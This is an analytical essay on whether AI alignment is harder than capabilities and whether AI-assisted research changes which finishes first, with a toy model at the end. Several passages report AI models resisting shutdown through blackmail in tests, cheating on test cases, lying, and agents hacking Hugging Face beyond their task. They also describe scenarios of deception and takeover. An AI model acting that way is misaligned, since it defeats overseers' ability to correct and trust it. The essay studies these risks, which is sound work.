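# Whether AI alignment is harder than AI capabilities, and whether AI assistance changes the outcome

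## The argument that AI help changes the speed but not the outcome

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its developers intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, such as write longer programs or run experiments without supervision. The two fields share people, tools and employers, but progress in capabilities doesn't necessarily bring alignment, because a highly capable system can effectively pursue something its developers never wanted. Many researchers fear that capabilities work will produce systems powerful enough to escape human control before alignment is solved.

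A common plan for solving alignment before AI becomes dangerous relies on AI systems to do much of the alignment research. But a system that can do alignment research can probably do capabilities research too, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to use it that way. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, and dangerous capabilities were already going to arrive first, they will still arrive first, but sooner.

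### The terms

Paul Christiano, who ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that a system is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what people want it to do. Because this definition depends on what the system is trying to do, a clumsy assistant that misreads a spreadsheet can be aligned, while a brilliant one that hides its mistakes to win approval is not. Christiano likened misaligned systems to bad employees, except that there might be ten of them for every human and they might be doing nearly all of the world's important thinking. He distinguishes alignment from the wider field of AI safety, which he described in 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions* as the study of whatever might go poorly with AI, including the political work that could make it go better.

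Older texts use other names for alignment. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about "the control problem". Following the book, *Don't worry about superintelligence*, a critical reply, defines this as the problem of how to control what a machine far more intelligent than any human would do. Christiano published his early essays under the heading *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, and one of them, *Scalable AI control*, defined AI control as the problem of getting AI systems to do what we want, to the best of their abilities. Several terms were already in use by November 2016, when Christiano (2016) compared three of them in *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”*.

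Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have since used "AI control" in a different sense, for safety measures meant to remain effective even if a system is misaligned and working against the people in charge of it. From here on, "alignment" refers to the problem that Bostrom, and Christiano in his early work, called control.

"AI assistance" means AI systems doing some or all of the research in alignment or capabilities. Automated alignment research is alignment research done mostly by AI systems. The speed-up factor is how many times faster a field progresses with AI assistance than without it. If AI assistance cuts ten years of research to two, the factor is five.

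### The argument in steps

The argument has no agreed author. It tends to turn up in online discussion as a short objection to somebody's research plan. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If dangerous AI capability arrives before alignment adequate to it, catastrophe is likely.
2. Alignment needs more work than capabilities, relative to the effort each receives.
3. AI assistance speeds up both kinds of research by about the same factor.
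4. Dangerous capability therefore still arrives before adequate alignment, only sooner.

"Catastrophe" here is close to what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a loss of control in the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* In this scenario, AI systems deceive their overseers, resist correction and take power that nobody granted them, until they are the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. "Adequate" means that safety takes few enough resources, given the competition developers actually face, that no loss of control results. Carlsmith does not ask for methods that would work on the most powerful AI anyone could ever build.

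That standard can rise with capabilities. In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano imagined a learning system whose user presses a button to reward good work. This works well for a weak system. But once the system can, for example, plan a party better than its user can judge the plan, the user will reward plans that look good over plans that are good. A system that aims only to get the button pressed also has reason to deceive or threaten the user. The developers must then accept worse alignment or keep doing extra research so that alignment "keeps up". Christiano called such methods unscalable. He worried that the extra work might be large compared with all of AI research, or might depend on insights nobody has yet had.

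Christiano thinks catastrophe is less likely than many of his colleagues do. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, he guessed that failures of alignment make the future about 10% worse in expectation, and admitted that he had made the number up. He pointed to several "saving throws": there may be no serious problem, ordinary trial and error may deal with it, researchers may solve it on paper in advance, or people may decline to build systems that would destroy what they value. Nearly all of these are reasons to doubt that dangerous capability will run ahead of alignment, not reasons to expect a good outcome if it does. When Filan asked him two years later about the case where humanity fails at alignment as badly as possible, Christiano put the loss close to total. *Don't worry about superintelligence* is more relaxed. It argues that it is rational to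 assume we will solve the control problem, and that fear of very improbable outcomes should not delay the benefits of AI.

The premise about work concerns how much work alignment needs relative to the effort it gets, so alignment need not be the harder intellectual problem. If alignment needs half as much research as capabilities but gets a tenth of the researchers, it takes five times as long. A much harder problem could likewise be solved early if enough people worked on it. In another early essay, *The steering problem*, Christiano considers how to turn human-level cognitive abilities into a program as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities. He thought this was probably much easier than building AI in the first place. That view does not by itself refute the premise, because an easier problem can still be solved late if few people work on it.

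An equal speed-up in both fields is plausible at first sight because so much alignment research is machine-learning research. People in both fields write code, train models and try to understand the results, and an assistant that halves the time needed to debug a training run does so whatever the run is for. If the speed-up factor is the same in both fields at every moment, the order of events cannot change. For example, if humans alone would reach dangerous capability in 20 years and adequate alignment in 30, a fivefold speed-up would shorten those times to 4 and 6 years, and alignment would still come after dangerous capability.

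### When humans alone would have succeeded

Now suppose that humans alone would have finished alignment in 15 years, with dangerous capability still 20 years off. The same fivefold help shortens these times to 3 years and 4 years, so alignment still comes first. Equal assistance doesn't change which one finishes first, and the argument is pessimistic only because it assumes that alignment needs more work, relative to the effort it gets, than capabilities do. Some defenders of AI assistance make this reply. They don't think they need to show that AI helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, and would be content with a technology that sped up both equally.

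If AI help speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally, events happen in the same order but with less time between them. In the example, a margin of five years shrinks to one. Legislatures and treaty negotiators do not work five times faster because AI laboratories do, so a government that needed three years to make every developer adopt the new alignment methods would no longer have enough time. The speedup could therefore turn a success that depended on such institutions into a failure.

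To isolate the effect of AI assistance, one should therefore ask whether a team of humans and AI systems keeps the balance between alignment and capabilities that humans alone would have had. The question "Will AI help solve alignment in time?" mixes the AI's contribution with the difficulty of alignment. If the problem was hopeless for humans alone, the team may fail too, even if the AI made nothing worse.

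Christiano has long judged success by a comparison of this kind. According to the AI Impacts summary, he wants to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a place as humans were in when building them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation much more pessimistic about alignment, instead defines success as guaranteeing that nobody ever creates unaligned intelligences. Carlsmith reasons similarly to Christiano about the point at which safe, superintelligent AI systems do their best to find a way of scaling further and report that they cannot. In that case, he writes, "it's not as though we humans would've done better." This is hard to fault as a comparison of ability, but a fair comparison also has to include time. Humans working alone might have had decades in which to fail, notice and start again, and an accelerated world may not allow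 that.

### Hope and doubt since 1965

The hope that machines will help humans control them is as old as the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, traces that idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But the machine would already have to be docile before anyone could rely on its advice about how to control it.

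Bostrom focused on the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002 he proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of the others. *Superintelligence* applied this idea to whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). If emulations came before other advanced AI, they would start with human-like motives and could work on the control problem at high speed. But emulation research might also lead to brain-inspired AI that nobody knew how to align, and society would have to survive two dangerous transitions when it might otherwise have faced only one.

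Bostrom also considered making humans cleverer. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, includes slowing the development of cognitive enhancement among the policies for debate. Cognitive enhancement raises the same difficulty as AI assistance, because cleverer researchers would make faster progress on the control problem but would also build the dangerous machines sooner.

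Christiano's essays of 2013 to 2016 are more hopeful about delegation. MIRI was then working on stable self-improvement, the problem of building an agent that is willing to modify itself and very probably keeps the same goal afterwards. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano imagined an AI that shares our values and estimates things as well as we do. He argued that it would estimate the value of having a successor about as well as humans would. He also considered the objection that careful developers might need so much certainty before each change that reckless competitors would race ahead. He answered that the problem "can be straightforwardly delegated to machine intelligences", since an AI with human-level reasoning is also human-level at judging whether a system is reliable. The remaining question was how much it helps to do the work in advance. His reasoning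 is persuasive if the AI already shares our values, but that assumption is in doubt.

A companion essay, *A possible stance for AI control research*, adds that later researchers will be more numerous, better informed and better equipped. Christiano considered the objection that some research is serial, meaning each step must wait for the one before, so adding people cannot speed it up. He argued that even a very strong version of this objection cancels only the advantage of numbers. Later researchers would still have better tools, and if AI is still far off, the field has more years to complete the steps in order.

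That last point fails if AI comes quickly, and *A note about differential technological development* is pessimistic for that reason. It predicts that alignment will need serial work as well as work that many people can do in parallel, and that there will be only a handful of years for the serial part once early forms of general AI exist. If the field has to rethink its approach three times before it sees the problem clearly, five years will hardly be enough, however large the field is. Thousands of AIs doing research would add a great deal of parallel labour, but it is much less clear that they would shorten the serial work.

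By the time of his 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano had a concrete method for using AI to help align AI, which he called iterated amplification. Training begins with a weak system and a smarter human overseer. As the system improves, the overseer uses several copies of it as assistants, so that the human and the copies together remain smarter than the system they are training. By the end, the human's role is minimal.

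In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to start by building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Leike thought this was the way to keep up if AI progress became very fast, because automated researchers might do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". He also wanted to make the first step easier. Researchers would align a system about as smart as themselves, run many copies of it, and have the copies work out how to align the next version. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left.

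Interest in the idea continued after the team ended. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes two competing feedback loops, one that improves capabilities and one that improves safety, and calls automated alignment research the most important way of using AI to make AI safe. OpenAI now aims to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and such a system would not be limited to alignment research.

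## Is alignment harder than capabilities?

The argument about AI help depends mostly on the premise that alignment needs more work than capabilities, relative to the effort each receives. Researchers often say more loosely that alignment is "harder", which can mean at least five different things. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

### Five meanings of "harder"

Alignment might be harder than capabilities in several ways. It might need more total work, measured in researcher-years, or more serial work, which extra people can't speed up. It might also have to be more reliable. A coding assistant that fails one time in a hundred is still worth paying for, but a system that tries to take over its developer's servers that often is not. Success might be harder to verify, too. It's easy to see whether a program runs or crashes, but a polite answer can come from a system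 whose goal is to help or from one whose goal is to keep its overseers from intervening. Finally, the aligned version of a system might run more slowly or do less than the unaligned one.

A solution can be simple and still be hard to find, as an example from the history of machine learning shows. Each unit of a neural network passes its input through a function. Most networks once used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that carries training signals badly through many layers. Its replacement, the ReLU, returns the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It takes one line of code and little compute, and anyone can check whether a network trains better with it. Yet the field took decades to discover and adopt it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, uses this example in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He thinks the solution to alignment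 may be equally simple once somebody has it. He writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

A safety measure can also be quick to build but expensive to run. For example, a company might make a system safer by having a second model of the same size check every action before the first model takes it. Engineers could perhaps build this in a few months, but it would roughly double the running cost for as long as the product existed.

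The argument about AI help is about which field finishes first, so it holds only if alignment takes more total work or a longer sequence of steps, relative to the effort each field gets. Reliability and checking matter because they affect both. If alignment must be very reliable, researchers have more failures to find and remove, and if they can't tell whether a method worked, they will spend years on methods that didn't. A high running cost need not delay the research, but it may stop developers from using the result.

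*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay written when OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven people, estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world and about 300 capabilities researchers for each of them. The estimate is old, and the ratio depends heavily on who counts as a capabilities researcher. But with a ratio anywhere near that size, alignment can require much less work than capabilities and still be finished later. For example, if dangerous capability needs 900,000 researcher-years and 90,000 people work on capabilities, it takes 10 years. If alignment needs 6,000 researcher-years and 300 people work on it, it takes 20 years, despite being 150 times less work. Ten times as many alignment researchers could do that work in two years if it could be divided evenly among them. But if some steps have to be done in sequence and take 12 years however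 many people work on them, alignment still arrives two years after dangerous capability.

*A note about differential technological development* gives a toy example of such a chain. In the example, aligning a general AI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Researchers can split 900 of those among themselves in short pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each. Different people can work on the four at the same time, but nobody can finish one before year 25. If general AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it forward by two years is fatal, even if it gets all the divisible work done.

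Capabilities research also has chains of steps that must be done in order. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. They have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds, and adding engineers doesn't remove the time those rounds take. Better tools could shorten the process. For example, a good enough simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once. Nobody seems to have measured whether alignment or capabilities has the longer chain, so claims about this rest on researchers' impressions of what is still missing.

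### The first attempt on a dangerous system

Most engineers learn from failure. Yudkowsky argues that alignment researchers can't learn from the failures that matter most, because an unaligned system operating at a dangerous level of intelligence would kill everyone on Earth, leaving nobody to try again. His examples of a dangerous system include one that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it can hack.

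Researchers can still experiment on weaker systems, but Yudkowsky expects those experiments to miss a great deal because some problems only arise in more capable systems. One such problem is that a system may deliberately deceive its programmers into thinking it is more aligned than it is. Lacking better information, he supposes that about half of the problems of superintelligence would naturally first appear after systems have started to deceive the people studying them. He also expects many of the problems to appear together after a sharp jump in capability.

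Yudkowsky would accept an imperfectly aligned system if it carried out some enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also writes that nothing on his list is impossible, and that humans would work out alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He treats the time limit as a separate difficulty, caused by other developers catching up. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

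The lack of retries affects total work only indirectly. When a capabilities experiment fails, the team usually loses money and starts again. Without retries, a team has to find its mistakes beforehand, and the extra work this takes depends on how much it can learn from systems that are still harmless.

Christiano answered Yudkowsky on this point in June 2022, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but not that researchers can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then, and he complained that Yudkowsky often conflated the two claims. He wrote that researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, and standards for understanding a model's internals that they could not yet meet. They could make progress on these with ordinary research methods. But he added that nothing forces a developer to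 solve the problem before going ahead. Christiano concluded that the lack of retries makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific problem much less.

*AGI Ruin* contains a partial answer. Yudkowsky allows that researchers could make later problems appear early, in the laboratory. This would help to the extent that they foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work on the real thing. His conditions seem too strict, since people can learn from an imperfect imitation of a problem and can reduce the risk without reproducing every problem. But a researcher who has dealt with nine problems in the laboratory can't know whether there were ten or forty. Christiano's reply shows that the lack of retries doesn't by itself make alignment harder than capabilities, but it leaves open how closely the laboratory problems will resemble the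 dangerous ones.

### Whether alignment carries over to stronger systems

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, gives a more specific reason to expect extra work. He claims that capabilities generalise further than alignment. In his view, a system that learns to think well in its training environments will at some point also think well in very different ones, but the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not carry over.

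Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulated worlds. The staff teach them to pursue objectives described in English, to let certain characters remove them from the game, and to leave the landscape of Minecraft alone. The systems also learn to answer moral questions as well as they answer any others. The staff decide that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes able to master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world. It still judges situations accurately, as it was trained to, but its training to accept being switched off stops working, and it starts deceiving people to avoid it. Soares calls this moment the "sharp left turn".

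His explanation is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think, because accurate beliefs and sound plans are useful for nearly everything. A false belief leads to bad predictions, so training corrects it. Training does not similarly correct a goal that matches the developers' wishes in every training case but departs from them elsewhere. Soares and Yudkowsky both compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it produced people who could reach the Moon but who also invented contraception.

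If Soares is right, alignment research on weak systems loses much of its value just when people need it, while capabilities research does not. Alignment would then need considerably more total work than its early successes suggest. But Soares says it is "flatly false" that he thinks alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. He regards it as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, perhaps a little trickier or a little easier than earlier ones. He is pessimistic because he sees almost nobody working on the parts he thinks are central. His view therefore supports the premise that alignment gets too little effort for the work it needs, but gives little support to the claim that it is the harder science.

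Some people think the opposite, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Their intuition is that recognising a good outcome is usually easier than bringing one about, so a system may know what people would want in a new situation long before it can do much there. But Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a capable system will probably understand what people want anyway, and that the difficulty is making it pursue that for its own sake.

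In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides. He thinks they disagree partly because they assume different amounts of supervision. A system that people keep checking and correcting as it learns can drift less far from what they want than one that learns and acts alone. He ends up mostly pessimistic. His approach is helpful because it turns a dispute about the nature of intelligence into a question about how companies will use AI. Companies are giving AI systems longer tasks with less supervision.

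The comparison with evolution is weaker than Soares makes it sound. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas AI developers control much of the process that produces AI. Soares concedes that people who can see the trouble coming have a better chance than natural selection had. He also admits that good results on measures of alignment can't reassure him, because he expects those results to improve before the sharp left turn. A proper technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might seeing systems pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, but he can't say in advance which levels.

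A milder version of the worry is that the target for alignment moves as systems improve, even without any sudden turn. This was Christiano's complaint about unscalable methods. Carlsmith similarly argues that safety methods that depend on limiting a system's abilities risk becoming obsolete, because the incentive to build more capable systems is strong. Researchers can't fully test an alignment method on a system that doesn't exist yet, so part of the work has to come after the capability it is for. If the safety tax also rises with capability, alignment falls further behind each time systems improve.

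Changes in what alignment requires are less of a problem if they are small from one model to the next. Jan Leike of Anthropic gives an encouraging example in *Alignment is not solved*. In tests in 2025, many leading models tried to blackmail people who were about to shut them down. Anthropic made some training data and reward signals aimed at this kind of failure. The blackmail rate fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there in later Claude models, so Anthropic did not have to solve the problem again for each one.

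### Aligned systems and attractive misaligned ones

Carlsmith states the claim that alignment is harder much more precisely. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some powerful kind of work, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The third premise of his argument for catastrophe is that it will be much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways on any input they receive in use than to build ones that do so on some inputs but are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway".

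Carlsmith's premise compares two finished products, an aligned system and a misaligned one. The aligned system needs all the capability of the misaligned one plus alignment, so the premise amounts to saying that the extra work is large. That extra work could still be less than the work on capability. If capability took 100 units of work and alignment another 50, an aligned system would take 50% more work than a misaligned one. Many people would call that much harder, even though alignment would be the smaller job. This doesn't undermine Carlsmith's argument, which only requires that developers be tempted by the product that takes less work.

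Carlsmith has two main reasons for thinking the extra work is large. First, developers can't give a system an objective directly, so they train it on a stand-in such as human ratings, which may leave out something important. Second, even a perfect measure of success can produce the wrong objective. Suppose developers train a program to reach the exits of mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. The program may learn to look for green arrows, and it will then go to the arrow even in a maze where the exit is somewhere else. Carlsmith also describes an experiment in which simulated creatures evolved to hide in trees from predators. They became so attached to trees that, past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave them.

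Developers may be able to avoid some of this work by building specialised systems, giving them only short-term goals, or restricting what they can access. Carlsmith takes these options seriously but expects commercial demand to push developers away from them, since people will want AI systems to run factories and companies over long periods. If customers and regulators get better at spotting misaligned behaviour, fewer misaligned systems will seem worth deploying.

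Carlsmith asks for good behaviour on the inputs a system will meet. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) asks for much more. He calls alignment "not solvable" because he concludes that there is no general way to guarantee that a complex system will stay aligned in open-ended use. He argues partly from the theory of computation. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which in practice means that the worst cases quickly become too large to compute. For systems powerful enough to run any program, no procedure can settle every case.

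These results are correct within their scope, but they don't show that alignment is harder than capabilities. No general procedure exists for certifying that an arbitrary program will always produce correct code, either, yet companies sell AI coding tools. Großmann describes the alignment results as worst-case and accepts that developers can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions.

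Großmann's point about scale is more relevant. If a system fails once in a million uses, ten million uses will produce about ten failures. That would be an excellent record for a coding tool, but it might not be good enough for alignment, because one misaligned copy could spread to other machines or affect many other systems. The two fields therefore differ in how much reliability they need. Großmann doesn't estimate how much work the extra reliability would take, so we can't infer from his paper which field will finish first.

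### Inspecting and retraining AI systems

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are more optimistic. Their essay *AI is easy to control* puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. It compares training an AI with raising a child. Parents can influence a child's brain only from outside, through rewards, punishments and good examples, and most children still grow up reasonably kind. AI developers can see every number inside a system and calculate how to change those numbers to get different behaviour. They also choose everything the system sees, and they can reset its memory and run the same experiment again, which no psychologist can do with a person. Pope and Belrose even expect training to remove secret plots, because the circuits that maintain a plot could be more useful for the task.

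In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes replies that seeing the numbers is a long way from understanding them. Explaining why a language model answered "apple" instead of "banana" might take decades of work, whereas aircraft designers can usually find out fairly soon why a plane pitches to the left. His main objection is that Pope and Belrose write as if all future AI will be like today's language models. Byrnes expects the most powerful systems to work more like brains and to keep learning as they act, so an experiment on such a system would go out of date as soon as the system learned something new. He also doubts that training would reliably remove a secret plan from a brain-like system, since a person can keep a secret desire for years while thinking about millions of other things.

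He grants that many of the optimistic claims would seem plausible if future AI is trained much like current language models, though he finds some pessimistic accounts plausible too. The leading systems are still language models, but Leike reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards for what it does, has become a much bigger part of how companies make them. This makes them somewhat more like the agents Byrnes worries about, though not brain-like.

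Pope and Belrose compare aligning an AI with raising a child, but the argument about AI help needs a comparison between alignment and capabilities. Even if they are right about the technology, capabilities researchers can inspect and retrain systems too, and they make models capable by calculating how to change their numbers. The essay gives good reasons to think that alignment takes less work than people once feared, but much weaker reasons to think that it takes less work than capabilities.

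### Work that serves both fields

After its first stage of training, a language model can only continue a text, so it may well respond to a question with a list of further questions. Developers train it to follow instructions, often by rewarding the answers that people prefer. This is alignment work, and it also makes the system far more useful. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

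This overlap is one of the better reasons to doubt the premise. Companies will pay for alignment work that improves their products, so counting only people with "alignment" in their job titles misses much of the effort. A highly capable system that ignores its instructions is also hard to sell, so it may be difficult for useful capability to get far ahead of alignment.

In practice, customers tolerate quite a lot of bad behavior. Leike recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on the test cases its code was supposed to pass and that OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, yet both were commercial products. Market pressure pushes companies to fix faults that customers notice and mind, but it gives them little reason to check whether a system behaves well because it expects to be watched.

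Soares, who also wrote *A note about differential technological development*, further objects to a defense he occasionally hears from researchers, that their work advances alignment more than capabilities. He thinks most such work does more harm than good. In his toy model, the indivisible 25-year pieces determine how soon alignment can be finished, so research that brings general AI closer takes away time those pieces need, however much of the divisible work it completes. The argument depends on such long pieces existing. If many people can do most of the remaining work at once, research that advances both fields could easily be worth the lost time.

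Because alignment and capabilities work overlap, it is hard to defend the claim that alignment as a whole is harder. Much alignment work gets done because products need it, and capabilities don't seem to be far ahead of that part. The claim is most plausible for work that doesn't improve any current product, such as finding out whether a system would still behave well if nobody could check it. Few people do this work, and it may require the longest sequences of steps.

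### Evidence from recent systems

The best evidence that alignment takes relatively little work comes from Anthropic's 2025 models. The company measures alignment with automated auditing. One AI system puts the model being tested into a scenario, such as running a shopping assistant for the dark web, and tries to get it to misbehave. Another judges the result. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as well aligned as Opus 4.5. Earlier in the year, Leike had been nervous enough about the trend to write an internal memo, which he now says didn't age well.

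He was most impressed by how effective simple interventions were. A modest amount of training data can change a model's behaviour a great deal, while making a model more capable takes an enormous training run. The same asymmetry applies to harmful changes. Leike thinks it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as clever, and Großmann cites work by Dev and colleagues in which removing the safety training from openly available models was relatively easy compared with increasing their knowledge of biology. This suggests that the visible part of alignment needs less work than capabilities, but that a developer's success with it may not last once other people can retrain the model.

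Leike cautions that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Tasks without clear measures of success have gone less well. Anthropic's research on overseeing stronger systems focused on such tasks for much of 2025 but made little progress, and the team doesn't really know why.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment team lead at Anthropic, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from much the same facts. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current language models pretty well aligned, and he would expect to succeed if the only task left were to train away faults that people can easily detect. He thinks the hard parts haven't arrived yet, because humans can still check a model's work directly and have mostly been able to spot misaligned models so far, often because the models wrote down their bad reasoning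 where anyone could read it.

In early 2024 Hubinger gave rough probabilities to three ways in which training might cause a catastrophe. He put 5–10% on a misaligned system emerging from scaling up the first stage of training alone, in which a model learns to predict text. He lowered this to 1–5% after two years in which larger models did not turn out that way. He put 10–15% on reinforcement learning picking out a misaligned character from the many that a model can imitate. Companies have seen this happen, but only in forms that were easy to spot. He expects more capable models to imitate more capable characters, which would hide their intentions better.

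The largest figure, 20–25%, was for training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business for profit. A system that does well at such tasks has reasons to gather money and influence and to protect itself. If its goals differ from its developers', it also has reasons to hide the difference. When Hubinger wrote, companies had done little training of this kind, so there was almost no evidence either way.

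Hubinger places alignment on a scale of difficulty drawn up by his colleague Chris Olah, on which building the steam engine is fairly easy, the Apollo programme is harder, and the mathematical problem of P versus NP is harder still. He thinks alignment could well be as hard as Apollo and that nothing so far rules this out. The scale doesn't account for how much effort goes into a problem. The United States reached the Moon within a decade of deciding to because it put hundreds of thousands of people on the job. A few hundred people would be much less likely to solve a problem that hard in the same time.

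An incident in 2026 showed that even easily detected faults were not yet under control. During testing, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Großmann reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, described this as a misalignment incident and found that agents had recognised the attack as unintended. One noted that the task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue". This fits Hubinger's description of the easy version of the problem, since the agent put its reasoning in plain words. It also suggests that the industry as a whole had not solved the easy version, although these were OpenAI's agents and Leike's encouraging results came mainly from Anthropic's.

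The evidence from September 2026 is mixed. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. That same month, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low" in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document that sets out the model's test results and risks.

With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had a capable model before it had one that was aligned enough to release. This is the order the argument predicts, and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid it. But this is only one model, and the decision to stop its release is little evidence of how much alignment work was missing, since the fix could take three weeks or three years. The decision also implies that the tests found a problem, so developers can still detect at least some failures before release at this level of capability.

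Anthropic's low risk rating does not by itself show that the model is well aligned, because risk also depends on what a system can do, what it has access to and how closely people watch it. A badly aligned system can be low-risk if it is weak or well guarded. Anthropic was also judging its own product. Even if the rating reflects only good alignment, it shows that alignment kept up with capabilities for this model, but not how much work that took or whether the same methods will be enough for the next one.

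A better measure would track, over several generations of models, the time between each model becoming capable enough to release and becoming aligned enough to release. If this delay grew while the number of alignment researchers also grew, that would be strong evidence that alignment needs more work than it is getting. A shrinking delay would count against the premise, but only for failures that the tests can detect.

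## What happens if AI speeds up both kinds of research equally

It is unclear from recent models whether alignment needs more work than it is getting. Suppose it does, and that AI speeds up both fields by the same factor. Christiano considered this case in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), when Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked him about making all AI research, including safety research, 20% faster. He answered that it "doesn't matter that much from an alignment perspective" because everything mostly just happens sooner. He added that there are smaller effects that are hard to reason about, such as how much computing hardware exists by then and what political changes come first.

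A small model shows why he is right in the simplest case and what must be true for the answer to apply in the real world. The model is an illustration and doesn't come from a published paper.

### The order of events

Let K be the work left before dangerous capability and S the work left before adequate alignment. Let L_K and L_S be the amounts of work that capabilities and alignment researchers, respectively, do per year without AI help. Humans alone would then reach dangerous capability in K/L_K years and adequate alignment in S/L_S years.

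Now AI multiplies both rates by a speed-up factor m(t), which may change from one month to the next. Instead of counting calendar years, we can add up the speed-up as it accumulates:

M(t) = ∫₀ᵗ m(u) du

A year without AI help adds 1 to M, and a year in which AI makes research ten times faster adds 10. M is therefore the number of years humans would have needed to get equally far without AI. By time t, researchers have done L_K × M(t) units of capabilities work and L_S × M(t) units of alignment work. They finish capabilities when M reaches K/L_K and alignment when M reaches S/L_S. Neither number depends on m. Since M only goes up, it reaches the smaller number first, however large or sudden the speed-up is.

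Even an intelligence explosion leaves the order of events alone, as long as alignment gets the same factor at every moment.

For example, suppose capabilities need 100 more units of work and alignment needs 150, and each field does 10 units a year. Without AI assistance, dangerous capability arrives at year 10 and adequate alignment at year 15. Suppose instead that from year 5, AI makes both fields ten times faster. Capabilities then have 50 units left and alignment has 100, and each field does 100 units a year, so dangerous capability arrives at year 5.5 and adequate alignment at year 6. Alignment is still late, but by six months instead of five years.

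The table shows what happens in the same example if AI helps the two fields by different amounts from year 5.

| Speed-up of capabilities | Speed-up of alignment | Dangerous capability | Adequate alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | year 10 | year 15 |
| 10 times | 10 times | year 5.5 | year 6 |
| 10 times | 5 times | year 5.5 | year 7 |
| 10 times | 20 times | year 5.5 | year 5.5 |
| 10 times | 30 times | year 5.5 | year 5.3 |

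The two fields finish together when AI speeds up alignment twice as much as capabilities. In general, the break-even ratio is the time alignment would still need without help, divided by the time capabilities would still need:

(S left / L_S) / (K left / L_K)

In year 5 this ratio is (100/10) / (50/10) = 2, so alignment comes first if AI speeds it up more than twice as much as it speeds up capabilities.

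In the example, the break-even ratio rises as the work gets done, from 1.5 at the start to 2 in year 5 and 6 in year 9, when alignment has 60 units left and capabilities only 10. An AI system that is unusually good at alignment research would therefore be far more valuable in year 5 than the same system would be in year 9. When alignment is ahead, the ratio starts below 1 and falls, so alignment could get less help than capabilities and still finish first.

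Equal help also has to arrive at the same time. Suppose we swap the numbers, so that alignment needs 100 units and capabilities need 150, and humans alone would finish alignment five years before capabilities. From year 5, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster, and dangerous capability arrives in year 6. If alignment gets the same tenfold help seven months later, it finishes just after year 6, so the delay has used up the whole five-year lead. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before most areas of safety research do. That would be bad news even if the safety areas caught up soon afterwards.

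### The same path at a higher speed

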